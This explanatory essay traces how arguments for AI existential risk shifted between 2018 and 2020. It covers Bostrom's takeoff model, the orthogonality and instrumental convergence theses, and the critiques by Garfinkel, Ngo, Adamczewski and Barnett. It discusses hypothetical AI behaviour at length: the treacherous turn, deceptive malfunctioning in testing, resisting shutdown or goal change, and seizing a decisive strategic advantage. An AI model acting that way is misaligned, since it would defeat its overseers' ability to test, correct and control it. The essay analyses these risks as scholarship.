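# The 2019 observation that arguments for AI risk had moved away from sudden takeoff and explicit goals

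## The argument for AI risk before 2018

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it deals with ordinary failures, such as a driverless car that misreads the road. A smaller part of the field, which emerged in the 2000s, deals with the possibility that a future AI system far more capable than any person could cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Writers in this area call either outcome an existential catastrophe. In 2019 several of them observed that the reasons given for taking this possibility seriously had changed over the previous few years, though the conclusion had stayed the same.

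The earlier reasons go back mainly to two writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist working outside the universities, developed them in essays from the early 2000s onward. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), gave them their fullest form. Their case, the older argument for short, has six steps:

1. People can build a machine that far outdoes them in nearly every kind of thinking.
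2. Once AI reaches roughly human ability, it will pass far beyond it, quickly enough for one system to gain a lead that nobody else can overturn.
3. Such a machine could have almost any final goal. Intelligence does not bring human values with it.
4. Whatever its final goal, the machine will very probably find survival, resources and power useful.
5. Human values are too intricate for designers to write down correctly, so the goal they give the machine will probably differ from what they want.
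6. Therefore, unless someone solves that problem beforehand, the default outcome is catastrophe.

Bostrom spread these steps over several chapters and never listed them together. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped the book's central argument chapter by chapter, and Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, reduced it to four premises and three conclusions. Vold and Harris conclude only that people could build an AI that threatens humanity. On Betz's reading, Bostrom made the stronger claim that catastrophe is a plausible default once machine intelligence takes off, and that such a takeoff is a serious possibility.

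In one of Bostrom's examples, a research group builds an AI and gives it the final goal "make the project's sponsor happy". A final goal is one the machine pursues for its own sake, unlike the subgoals it adopts along the way. While the machine is weak, it does the job much as the group hoped, giving the sponsor helpful answers, being good company and making money. The older argument concerns what happens when the machine becomes much more intelligent than its builders.

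### From human-level AI to a decisive lead

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He thought one could be reached by several technical routes, including simulating a human brain in detail, so his argument did not depend on any single research programme.

The idea that such a machine might follow soon after the first human-level one is older than either writer. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process behind it, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement.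 Bostrom thought that a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own architecture without surpassing humans at everything, would be enough to start it.

How long would the explosion take? The usual word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it is takeoff, and Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the clock. *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of his fourth chapter for an online reading group, gives the categories. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. To compare them Bostrom used a simple equation:

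Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. The higher it is, the less a given amount of effort improves the system.

Bostrom expected the effort to grow. A machine near human level would attract money and researchers, and after a point he called the crossover, most of the effort to improve the machine would come from the machine itself. Each gain in intelligence would then add to the effort behind the next. He also saw ways recalcitrance might be low. An otherwise finished system might lack only a single insight. A machine that could read with understanding could quickly read the whole internet, and its owners could multiply its size by buying more hardware.

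The speed of a takeoff depends heavily on recalcitrance. Suppose that after the crossover the effort is proportional to the machine's intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of growth is proportional to I, which gives exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance instead falls in inverse proportion to I, the rate of growth is proportional to I², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, so intelligence would in theory become infinite on a definite date, though in practice some physical limit would stop it first. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. Yudkowsky expected a takeoff near the fast end, lasting weeks or hours rather than years.

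Speed matters because if the leading project goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in a week, a rival six months behind has no time to catch up. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Adamczewski later explained that this is one of the steps for which the argument needs a sudden jump in capability.

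Bostrom's sixth chapter covers the skills that would let a computer program take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, lists several of these "superpowers", including amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing against opposition and manipulating people. A machine with some of them could use them to acquire the rest. For instance, strong research skills might let it build the social skills it lacks.

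In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader cited a few hundred Spaniards' overthrow of the Aztec and Inca empires as a historical example of a decisive advantage. Others objected that disease and many local rebels had also helped the Spaniards. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have human allies too, and that its takeover might look from the outside like a war between human factions, one of which was following the AI's advice.

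Most of Bostrom's book concerns a world in which one AI system becomes dominant, but he did not assume that this was inevitable. He gave a chapter to what he called multipolar outcomes, in which many AIs and their owners share power. Among other things, he considered how cheap digital workers that could be copied endlessly would affect human wages.

### Almost any goal, and the same few subgoals

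In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) formulated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so a brilliant agent and a dull one could in principle want the same thing. A machine clever enough to run the world therefore might not be wise enough to see what its sponsor meant. If intelligence and final goals were the orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph, nearly every point on it would represent a possible machine.

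Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that this skill doesn't determine what someone cares about. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner, and he would use that skill to move all his suffering to Tuesdays. Bostrom argued similarly that even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

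He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, later defended a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist.

Bostrom thought people resisted the thesis partly because the only intelligent beings they knew were human. He quoted Yudkowsky on the covers of old science fiction magazines, where a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would be attracted to human women. An AI could be even stranger than such a creature, because it would not have evolved. Its one final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible.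 Bostrom added that goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things help with almost every goal, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. This makes some prediction possible even if an agent's final goal could be anything. Survival is one example, since an agent that continues to exist can keep working toward its goal. An agent also has reason to keep its final goal from being changed, because a future self with a different goal would stop pursuing the current one. Greater intelligence and more resources are also useful for almost every goal.

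The sponsor's AI fits the pattern because it would stop working for the sponsor's happiness if somebody switched it off or rewrote its goal, and extra money and computing power would make that happiness more secure. This reasoning doesn't depend on the AI fearing death or loving power. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, whose work Bostrom built on, had written of "basic drives" in AI systems. Bostrom thought the phrase was likely to mislead, since most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, even though they have no drive to do so.

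The thesis covers a wide range of goals, but not all of them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mention the goal of doing nothing, for which money is not much use. They also explain why the convergent subgoals are dangerous to people. Even without any ill will, an AI with enough power might seize resources that humans live on, and might disempower humans to stop them from interfering.

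### The wrong goal, discovered too late

None of this would matter if the machine's final goal were the right one. Getting it right is the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. The older argument usually pictures the goal as explicit: designers write down an objective, often in the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and the machine then looks for the action that brings about the highest number. (Whether advanced AI would work like that at all became a subject of dispute later.)

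People care about a great many things and leave most of them unsaid. Bales and colleagues compare the situation to the story of King Midas, whose wish came true exactly as he worded it. Yudkowsky argued in his essays that if a goal leaves out one thing people value, a powerful optimiser can produce a future that scores perfectly on the rest and that nobody would want. For example, a machine might be given the harmless-sounding goal "Make the project's sponsor happy." As the machine grows more capable, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably than good service. The sponsor would hate the idea, but the goal as written covers only the sponsor's happiness, not the sponsor's opinion of the method.

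Engineers usually find mistakes of this sort by testing. Bostrom doubts that testing would be enough because of the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against its makers once it is strong enough to succeed. In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which smarter systems really are safer. Better driverless cars crash less, and more precise military robots kill fewer bystanders. Researchers then test a general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from the outside world, and release it because it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. The sponsor's AI would pass the same tests. If it thought of the electrodes before it had a decisive strategic advantage, it would have reason to hide the idea until nobody could stop it.

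Bostrom warned against reading the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI might not even try to survive testing. If it calculates that shutting it down would lead its programmers to build a successor with a similar utility function, it might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failed system believe they have learnt something and place more trust in the next one.

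He divided the possible defences into limiting what the AI can do and shaping what it is trying to do. He doubted that limits would hold against a superintelligence, because it would probably see ways of acting on the world that the people controlling it had missed. That left shaping its goals, which people would have to get right before the takeoff, since a machine with a decisive strategic advantage would not allow a second attempt.

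### The people behind the argument, and the money that followed it

The community that formed around these ideas was small. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. When Bostrom's book came out in 2014, he was directing the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which he had founded (Chen 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). He wrote the book partly to draw attention to the risk and partly, as he said in the interview *Letter from Utopia*, to show people specific research projects they could take up.

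AI laboratories became involved in AI safety later. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, a 2014 interview with Bostrom, reports that Google had bought the AI company DeepMind that year and set up a safety and ethics review board. Within a few years, DeepMind and OpenAI, a laboratory founded in 2015, each had a safety team. Many members of these teams were machine-learning researchers, who worked daily with systems that learn from data.

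Much of the money and many of the recruits for work on AI risk came through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their income and careers. The older argument appealed to them because if there was a real chance that AI would end humanity's future, and hardly anyone was working to prevent it, one more researcher or grant might do a great deal of good.

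Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, write that such arguments had motivated millions of dollars in philanthropic spending and many career changes. They were also describing their own work, since their organisation, 80,000 Hours, gives career advice within the movement and had recommended the field. They report that their guest, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, said very little had been written about how an AI accident could become an existential catastrophe, apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays.

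## What was said to have changed, and who said it

Between 2018 and early 2020, at least four people publicly described a change in the arguments, though not all of them described the same one. All of them belonged to the community they were describing. The first was Ben Garfinkel, the researcher 80,000 Hours interviewed in 2020, who raised the subject at an effective altruism conference in London.

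### Garfinkel on "justification drift"

In 2018, AI still received a fairly small share of effective altruist funding. About 5% of the grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, the main funder in the area, went to risks from AI. But career advisers were recommending the field, and more and more people were considering moving into it. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, said this made it a good time to ask whether the community's original reasons for being interested in AI were still valid.

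Garfinkel began with the simplest reason, that AI will change the world enormously. He agreed that it probably would, but didn't think this was enough, because people can't always steer a large change. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to turn out well for people today would have had little idea what to do. Garfinkel then considered three more specific worries. AI might make war between great powers more likely, which he called instability. Decisions about AI might fix some feature of the world for a very long time, which he called lock-in. Or an advanced system might cause a catastrophe nobody intended, which he called an accident.

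The older argument is about accidents. Garfinkel complained that hardly any sceptical expert had gone through it point by point, and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written most of it before the recent success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. In their standard story, a machine becomes enormously capable and somebody then gives it a goal. Garfinkel pointed out that machine-learning researchers usually choose a goal or a source of feedback first, and the system becomes more capable as it trains. He also doubted that human preferences would be so hard for a machine to learn just because nobody can state them precisely. Researchers have trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can state precisely how to do those things either.

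Near the end of the talk, he turned from his own objections to the community's reasoning and warned of what he called justification drift. He said that if people's interest in AI stayed constant while their reasons for it changed, that would be a "potential check engine light", since they might be looking for reasons to keep a conclusion they already liked. He left this as a hypothetical in the talk, but someone in the audience then asked whether he had seen it happen.

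Garfinkel said he had seen the arguments for AI risk change to some extent, and gave himself as an example. He had become interested in AI because of accidents and now gave relatively more weight to instability, a change of emphasis he allowed might have been sensible. He had also spoken to technical researchers who used to worry about an intelligence explosion. They were still worried about accidents, but their arguments no longer depended on one system making a massive jump. He didn't say who the researchers were or how many he had spoken to.

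He thought AI was more promising than most other areas, partly because so few people worked on it, and he was not telling people to leave the field. He guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. His complaint was about the published arguments, and he believed there were many others that people had shared only in conversation or had never written down.

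### Ngo's six arguments

In January 2019 Richard Ngo, who described himself as a newcomer to the field, attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had organised it. Ngo had heard several reasons for worrying about AI before and had taken them for facets of one idea. At the conference he was struck by how much people's reasons varied. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, listed six arguments and claimed that a person could believe any one of them without believing the rest:

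1. Maximisers are dangerous. This is the older argument in brief. Ngo's version rests on the claim that a superintelligence will behave as if it were maximising some utility function, because behaving otherwise is irrational.
2. The target loading problem. Even people who knew exactly what they wanted a superintelligence to do would not know how to make it try to do that. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans want many other things. Neural networks learn from a finite number of examples, and they may extrapolate from them in ways no human would.
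3. The prosaic alignment problem. Developers may build human-level AI without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence (Ngo's word for such AI is "prosaic"). These systems soon control the most important companies and earn most of the money. Anyone who slows down to make their AI safer loses to competitors, and eventually the systems' decisions become too complex for people to judge or correct.
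4. The human safety problem. No human being is safe with absolute power, so an AI that carries out the values of even a very altruistic person may produce a bad future. Ngo imagined running his own brain for a billion years and thought his values would very likely drift somewhere his present self would reject.
5. Misuse and vulnerabilities. An AI that always does what its owners intend could still help them invent terrible weapons or make a dictatorship permanent. Bugs or hackers could also cause a catastrophe if AI were running some enormous project, such as engineering the climate.
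6. The argument from large impacts. In the weak version, AI will change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, so it is worth finding out how to direct the change. In the strong version, AI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet, and the most intelligent one will end up in control unless people find a reliable way to prevent it.

Ngo described the argument about maximisers as Yudkowsky and Bostrom's main thesis when they founded the field. He noted that two of its premises already had well-known critics. Eric Drexler and Rohin Shah had questioned whether expected utility maximisation was relevant to advanced AI, and Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano had disagreed that AI's intelligence would increase very quickly and discontinuously. Ngo thought most of the other arguments grew out of the maximiser argument, especially those about target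 loading and prosaic AI. But only the maximiser argument depends on a machine improving too quickly for anyone to correct it. In the prosaic version, people lose control through ordinary economic competition among many AI systems and many owners.

Ngo said at the time that his six categories were subjective and overlapped a good deal. In a note he later added to the post, he wrote that he now saw maximisers, target loading, prosaic AI and the "second species" version of large impacts as parts of one core argument, which he had since worked out in a longer report. He also no longer thought of human safety as an AI safety problem. That leaves three arguments: the core one, misuse, and the weak version of large impacts. Sorting the same conversations this way would have shown much less variety.

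In 2019, though, the variety bothered him. He thought one strong argument was worth more than many weak ones, and he wrote that it was a warning sign when people changed their reasons for a conclusion but kept the conclusion. He also gave an innocent explanation, crediting it to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people could have worried that governments would use them deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be far larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have had members with each of these fears and still have been right to worry.

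### Wei Dai's objection and the four changes

Ngo posted the piece on 23 January 2019. One reply came from Wei Dai, who had taken part in these discussions since the early days and whose ideas were the main inspiration for the human safety argument. Dai thought the warning was unfair if Ngo meant it to apply to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others who had been there from the start. He said that many of the supposedly newer arguments had come up in early discussions, but that perhaps nobody had later written them up clearly or emphasised them as much as the danger of maximisers.

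One of Dai's examples was Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Dai saw this as a response to the unreliability of human values. Even earlier, Yudkowsky had described a "Sysop Scenario", in which an AI would in effect replace the laws of physics with safer rules, so that people could no longer exploit some of the real laws' vulnerabilities. Early writers had also wanted a singleton, a single agency in charge of the world, partly because they expected one AI to race ahead of everyone else. But some of them, including Dai, also feared that competition among many powerful AIs would unavoidably lead to a bad outcome, for reasons like those in the prosaic argument.

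These examples are precursors of three items on Ngo's list: human safety, vulnerabilities, and the competitive part of the prosaic argument. Dai gave no precursor for target loading, so his objection counts against only some of the apparent change.

Ngo apologised and rewrote the passage. In the version Dai quoted, Ngo warned about cases where "your conclusions" stay the same but "your reasons" for holding them change, especially when the beliefs matter to "your social group". The revised warning is about the conclusions "of a field" and "the reasons given" for them. This wording allows for the possibility that nobody changed their mind, since a field's stated reasons can change when different people are giving them. In the preceding sentence, Ngo had called the large number of arguments "evidence against their quality", and weakened this to "(weak) evidence".

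He then tried to say what had changed in the field over the previous decade, and named four things:

- Researchers were much more concerned about target loading, including the possibility that training produces a system with objectives of its own.
- They put less emphasis on recursive self-improvement as a reason why AI would be dangerous, and more on what happens when developers use more computing hardware. Ngo believed that a larger share of them now expected a slow takeoff.
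- They considered the alignment of prosaic AI both more important and more tractable.
- Critics had made significant objections to coherence arguments, which say that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility if it is to avoid certain losing patterns of choice. The critics doubted that this gave any reason to expect AGI to pursue long-term goals insatiably.

Of the four changes, only those concerning self-improvement and coherence necessarily remove part of the older argument. Someone could become more worried about target loading, or more hopeful about work on prosaic AI, and still believe everything in *Superintelligence*, so not all four changes are signs that researchers had given up on Bostrom's case.

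Ngo said he had a very limited view of the field's history and would be happy to be corrected about the list. He suggested that new people might have arrived with other views, some of the original proponents might have changed their minds, or only the emphasis might have changed, and he had no strong opinion on how much each had contributed. One commenter accepted that the changes were real but thought they were no larger than one would expect in a field that was actually important.

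### Adamczewski's three features

Tom Adamczewski started from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, rather than from conversations as Garfinkel and Ngo had. He did the work at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and posted it on his blog, Fragile Credences, on 25 May 2019 as *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019). He picked out three features of the book's case: the alignment problem is the source of the risk, AI capabilities will jump sharply and discontinuously, and an existential catastrophe is likely as a result.

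Adamczewski then looked at which of these features the recently prominent arguments kept. Christiano and Katja Grace keep the alignment problem but drop the jump. They argue that unaligned AI systems could spread gradually through the economy until human values have little influence on the future. Adamczewski thought they were agnostic about whether to call this an existential risk. Other writers drop the alignment problem as well. They fear that people will misuse AI, that it will make war between great powers more likely, or that competition will erode what people value. None of these dangers depends crucially on a jump, and Adamczewski thought they would rarely be existential.

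His scheme shows a cost that is easy to miss in a list like Ngo's. A person who stops believing in the jump can still find plenty of reasons to worry about AI, but many of them support a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. Somebody who moved from the treacherous turn to great-power war, for example, would have changed both the reason and the size of the expected disaster. (Garfinkel, whose own interest had moved in roughly that direction, had warned in his talk that even a mid-sized war might not matter much to someone concerned only with the very long term.)

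Adamczewski and Ngo agreed that researchers had come to rely less on a sudden jump, but only Ngo included a change in how people thought about a machine's goals. Explicit goals are not among Adamczewski's three features. He treated the alignment problem as common to the older argument and Christiano's, whether designers write the goal down or a system acquires it in training. Ngo's list separates these two cases.

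Adamczewski also complained that people had generally made the newer arguments in less detail than the early ones. One reader who summarised his document described them as scattered over a few blog posts. The reader found it unclear why misuse, war or competition should be a special danger of AI rather than of any important technology, and why people could not correct a gradual alignment failure while the systems were still weak. The reader said they were motivated most by the idea that AI would have a large impact and that it was worth trying to make that impact good. Garfinkel had found a very similar reason insufficient the year before.

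Adamczewski was also concerned that outsiders often couldn't tell which argument had persuaded a given person. He sketched three attitudes among people who care most about the long-term future. Some work on AI because they think a discontinuity is probable. Others have reasons that don't involve one. A third group thinks a discontinuity is merely possible but sees no other plausible way to affect the distant future. A reader suggested a fourth attitude, which they thought was common. People with this attitude think a discontinuity is less likely than not, perhaps much less, but still likely enough to deserve serious attention. They could doubt that a sudden jump will happen and still rely on the older argument. This makes the shift harder to measure, because the number of people who expect a jump could fall without a fall in the number who worry about AI because a jump might happen.

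The division into older and newer arguments is also less neat than Adamczewski's summary suggests. One reader pointed out that some early work was about how a mind could keep its values while modifying itself, which is unrelated to sudden growth. The more recent worry about arms races, however, depends on people expecting a sudden gain, because otherwise they would have less reason to race. The reader also noted that some people in 2010 surely already thought misuse was the main danger, and they may have joined the community between then and 2019.

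### Barnett on utility functions

Around January 2020 Matthew Barnett raised the subject again in comments on LessWrong, the internet forum Yudkowsky had founded. He argued that safety research done long before anyone builds advanced AI may be of little use, because people are bad at predicting technology. He used the forum's own past as an example. Five or ten years earlier, he said, people there had thought they could safely assume that a future AI would maximise a utility function, even if they knew nothing about its design. In the few years before he wrote, he said, many of them had rejected this assumption or decided that it was vacuous or too vague to support an argument.

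Barnett described a similar change in views about self-improvement. People had assumed that an AI's first priority would be to increase its own intelligence, so researchers had studied how a system could keep improving itself in a stable way. Many had since rejected the assumption or concluded that the research was not a priority. He took no firm position on whether they were right.

Another commenter agreed that people were writing about different things but couldn't remember anyone dismissing utility functions as a useful way to think about agents, and asked for names. Barnett cited a rebuttal of the argument from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under that theorem, an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. He also cited Drexler's view that researchers should not picture future AI as having one long-term utility function, and a 2014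 post in which Christiano argued that stable self-improvement would be solved as a special case of reasoning under uncertainty. Barnett admitted that the debate was far from settled.

Three or four sources are enough to show that respected people had made these criticisms, but not that many readers had accepted them, which was Barnett's claim. Christiano's post came out in the same year as *Superintelligence*, so at least one of the criticisms is as old as the fullest version of the argument it concerns. When the other commenter pressed him, Barnett explained that he meant only that researchers might not yet be able to do productive work on utility functions and self-improvement, not that these problems were unreal. A researcher could agree with that and still think Bostrom had described the danger correctly.

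In a separate exchange, someone asked Barnett whether AI safety researchers had stopped accepting any core argument of Bostrom's book. He answered that many researchers he had talked to were suspicious of the idea that a single project would leap ahead of the rest of the world, though some still expected a fast takeoff. The two then disagreed about what counts as a new argument. They discussed the possibility that a trained system has different objectives from the ones its developers trained it on. Barnett considered this a refinement of the traditional argument because it splits the problem of aligning an AI's values into two levels. The other commenter considered it a separate problem because either level could fail without the other. Ngo had listed much the same concern as one of his four changes, but by Barnett's definition it would not be a change of argument.

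### The charge of a quiet retreat

Garfinkel, Ngo, Adamczewski and Barnett did not accuse the people behind the older argument of ceasing to believe it, dropping it without saying so and still asserting its conclusion, though one could make that harsher accusation from the same facts. The only person Garfinkel named as an example of drift was himself, and he did so in front of an audience. Adamczewski wrote that other arguments had become prominent, which doesn't imply that anyone had abandoned Bostrom's.

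Barnett went furthest, taking the change as evidence that the old arguments had not been convincing. He asked why researchers would change their arguments if the old ones had been sound. But he said his conclusion would hold even if the new arguments came from different people, so he was criticising the arguments, not anyone's honesty. Ngo changed his original sentence because Dai had worried that readers could take it as a criticism of particular people.

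The disagreements were public. In January 2019 Ngo could name critics of both ideas, a sudden takeoff and a machine that maximises an explicit goal, and at least one of them, Christiano, was a leading source of the newer arguments. Garfinkel and Adamczewski complained instead that people who worried about AI often had not published, or made clear, which reasons they found convincing.

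## Sudden jumps in AI capability: what the argument needed and what has been found

Garfinkel, Ngo and Adamczewski all reported that arguments for AI risk had come to rely less on a sudden jump in AI capability. How much this matters depends on which steps of the older argument need a jump and on what counts as one, because people in this debate have used "fast", "hard" and "discontinuous" takeoff to mean several different things.

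### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, measures its size in years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating until 2020, gives an example. Five years ago a technology scored 600 units, and it had been gaining two units a year. Now a new version scores 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate, and it took five:

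Size of discontinuity = 200/2 − 5 = 95 years

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between ten and a hundred years and large if it is more.

By this measure, a technology can improve very fast without any discontinuity. Suppose an AI system's score rises eightfold in a year, which is three doublings. If the score had long been doubling every four months, the rise matches the trend and the discontinuity is zero. If the score had been doubling every four years, the same rise is twelve years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of eleven years.

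Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a different test in a February 2018 post called "Takeoff speeds". By his definition, which AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be far faster than the growth people are used to.

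The two tests can disagree. In the following made-up economy, AI output grows tenfold every year and everything else stays the same:

| Year | AI output | Other output | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 100 | 100.125 | |
| 1 | 1.25 | 100 | 101.25 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 100 | 112.5 | 11% |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | 225 | 100% |
| 4 | 1,250 | 100 | 1,350 | 500% |

The first one-year doubling of total output comes between year 2 and year 3. Output had grown by only about an eighth over the four years before that, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. But AI output stayed on its trend throughout, and anyone who knew the figures for the first two years could have predicted the rest.

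*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point with graphs. One reply is evidently Christiano's, since its writer refers to the original probability of a fast takeoff as his own. He calculates the growth rate above which a takeoff would count as fast rather than slow in a model like this one. At that rate, AI output triples every year and takes about four years to grow from almost nothing to the level of human output, roughly doubling the total. The economy doubles in a single year only after that. He adds that people and AI systems would probably produce more together than separately, which would spread the gains over a longer time.

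In the same reply, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from an earlier 30% to 40–50%. But his probability for the really abrupt scenarios, which another writer had compared to teleportation, had fallen below 10%. He had become more confident that takeoff would be continuous, even though he now expected it to be faster.

Measuring a discontinuity also requires judgement about the shape of the earlier trend. AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities of ten years or more in the tonnage of the British navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, assuming that growth should have been linear or exponential. If one instead fits a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it is vertical, there are none. Economic growth over the past ten thousand years also fits a hyperbola fairly well, so on a scale of millennia, one could call the industrial revolution either a jump or a continuation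 of the curve.

### Self-improvement and the leading project

Recursive self-improvement is a possible cause of a discontinuity, but is easily confused with one. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. It might still look much like a jump to people living through it.

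Sammy Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, explained that a discontinuity would also require the ability of AI to improve AI to go from absent to present all at once. Martin thought it more natural to expect systems that speed up research a little, then systems that speed it up more. He redrew a graph from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's version, progress is fairly steady until AI reaches human level, then speeds up, and speeds up again when AI is doing most of the work of improvement. In Martin's version, progress accelerates throughout, so AI reaches human level sooner. Beyond that point, the two curves climb at about the same rate.

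A project can also pull ahead of its rivals without any unusual change in the overall trend. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table of writers' views, treats these as separate questions. Yudkowsky's scenario has an intelligence explosion, a discontinuity and a single winner. Christiano's has only the intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo's has an intelligence explosion and a single winner but no discontinuity.

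### What the older argument loses without a jump

Adamczewski thought three claims in Bostrom's case depended on a discontinuity: that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people could not solve the alignment problem by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely.

A reader who summarised Adamczewski's document gave a reason for the first of these claims. To dominate everyone, an AI has to be much more powerful than every other AI, not just more powerful than people. If many projects improve together, other systems nearly as good will already exist when each new one appears.

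Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, replied that a lead of months might be enough. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the past three centuries the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier, as the Germany of 1939 might have done if it had appeared in 1910. At that speed, a thirty-year lead shrinks to between about four months and three years.

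Kokotajlo thought an AI company could stay that far ahead, because it could live on investors' money for years and keep its discoveries to itself. Spying might not close the gap quickly, since the Soviet Union got an atomic bomb four years after the United States even with agents inside the Manhattan Project. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even if Christiano was right about the shape of the takeoff.

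Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, which puts it one year ahead. If the rivals speed up tenfold, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000 secret ideas, which is hard if most of its progress comes from public research. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible, for instance if one corporation did 30% of the relevant research. By his account, Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead in this way but doubted that a company could.

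A project could gain a decisive lead without a discontinuity, but a large enough jump would give it that lead automatically. Without such a jump, anyone predicting a decisive lead has to explain how the project keeps its secrets and why its rivals can't catch up. Kokotajlo's correction shows that this is harder than it first seems.

The claim about trial and error depends at least as much on speed. In his 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel said that if progress is gradual, people will probably see minor versions of a safety problem before extreme ones. Fairly competent and fairly important AI systems would go wrong in ways that don't destroy the world. He compared this with climate change. Governments are handling it badly, he said, but they are much better off than if the climate had changed completely overnight.

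Martin gave a more technical reason why continuity helps. In some alignment proposals, trusted AI systems supervise a slightly stronger one, which then helps supervise the next. A large jump would break this chain, because the supervisor would be far less capable than the system it was checking. In a continuous takeoff, the chain might hold even if the process were very quick.

Not everyone thought gradual progress would be enough. One of the readers who discussed Adamczewski's document was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, and became less sure the shorter it got. This reader imagined decades of worsening accidents in which every accident starts a political fight, some countries ban the research, others speed it up, and nobody finds a solution before the last accident. (Whether people would fix early failures is the main dispute about the newer arguments.)

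Speed alone could also defeat trial and error. If engineers need six months to understand a failure and a new generation of AI arrives every three months, each repair will be two generations late, even if capability improves smoothly. Bostrom's claim that people get only one attempt holds only if there is a jump or if the takeoff is short compared with the time repairs take.

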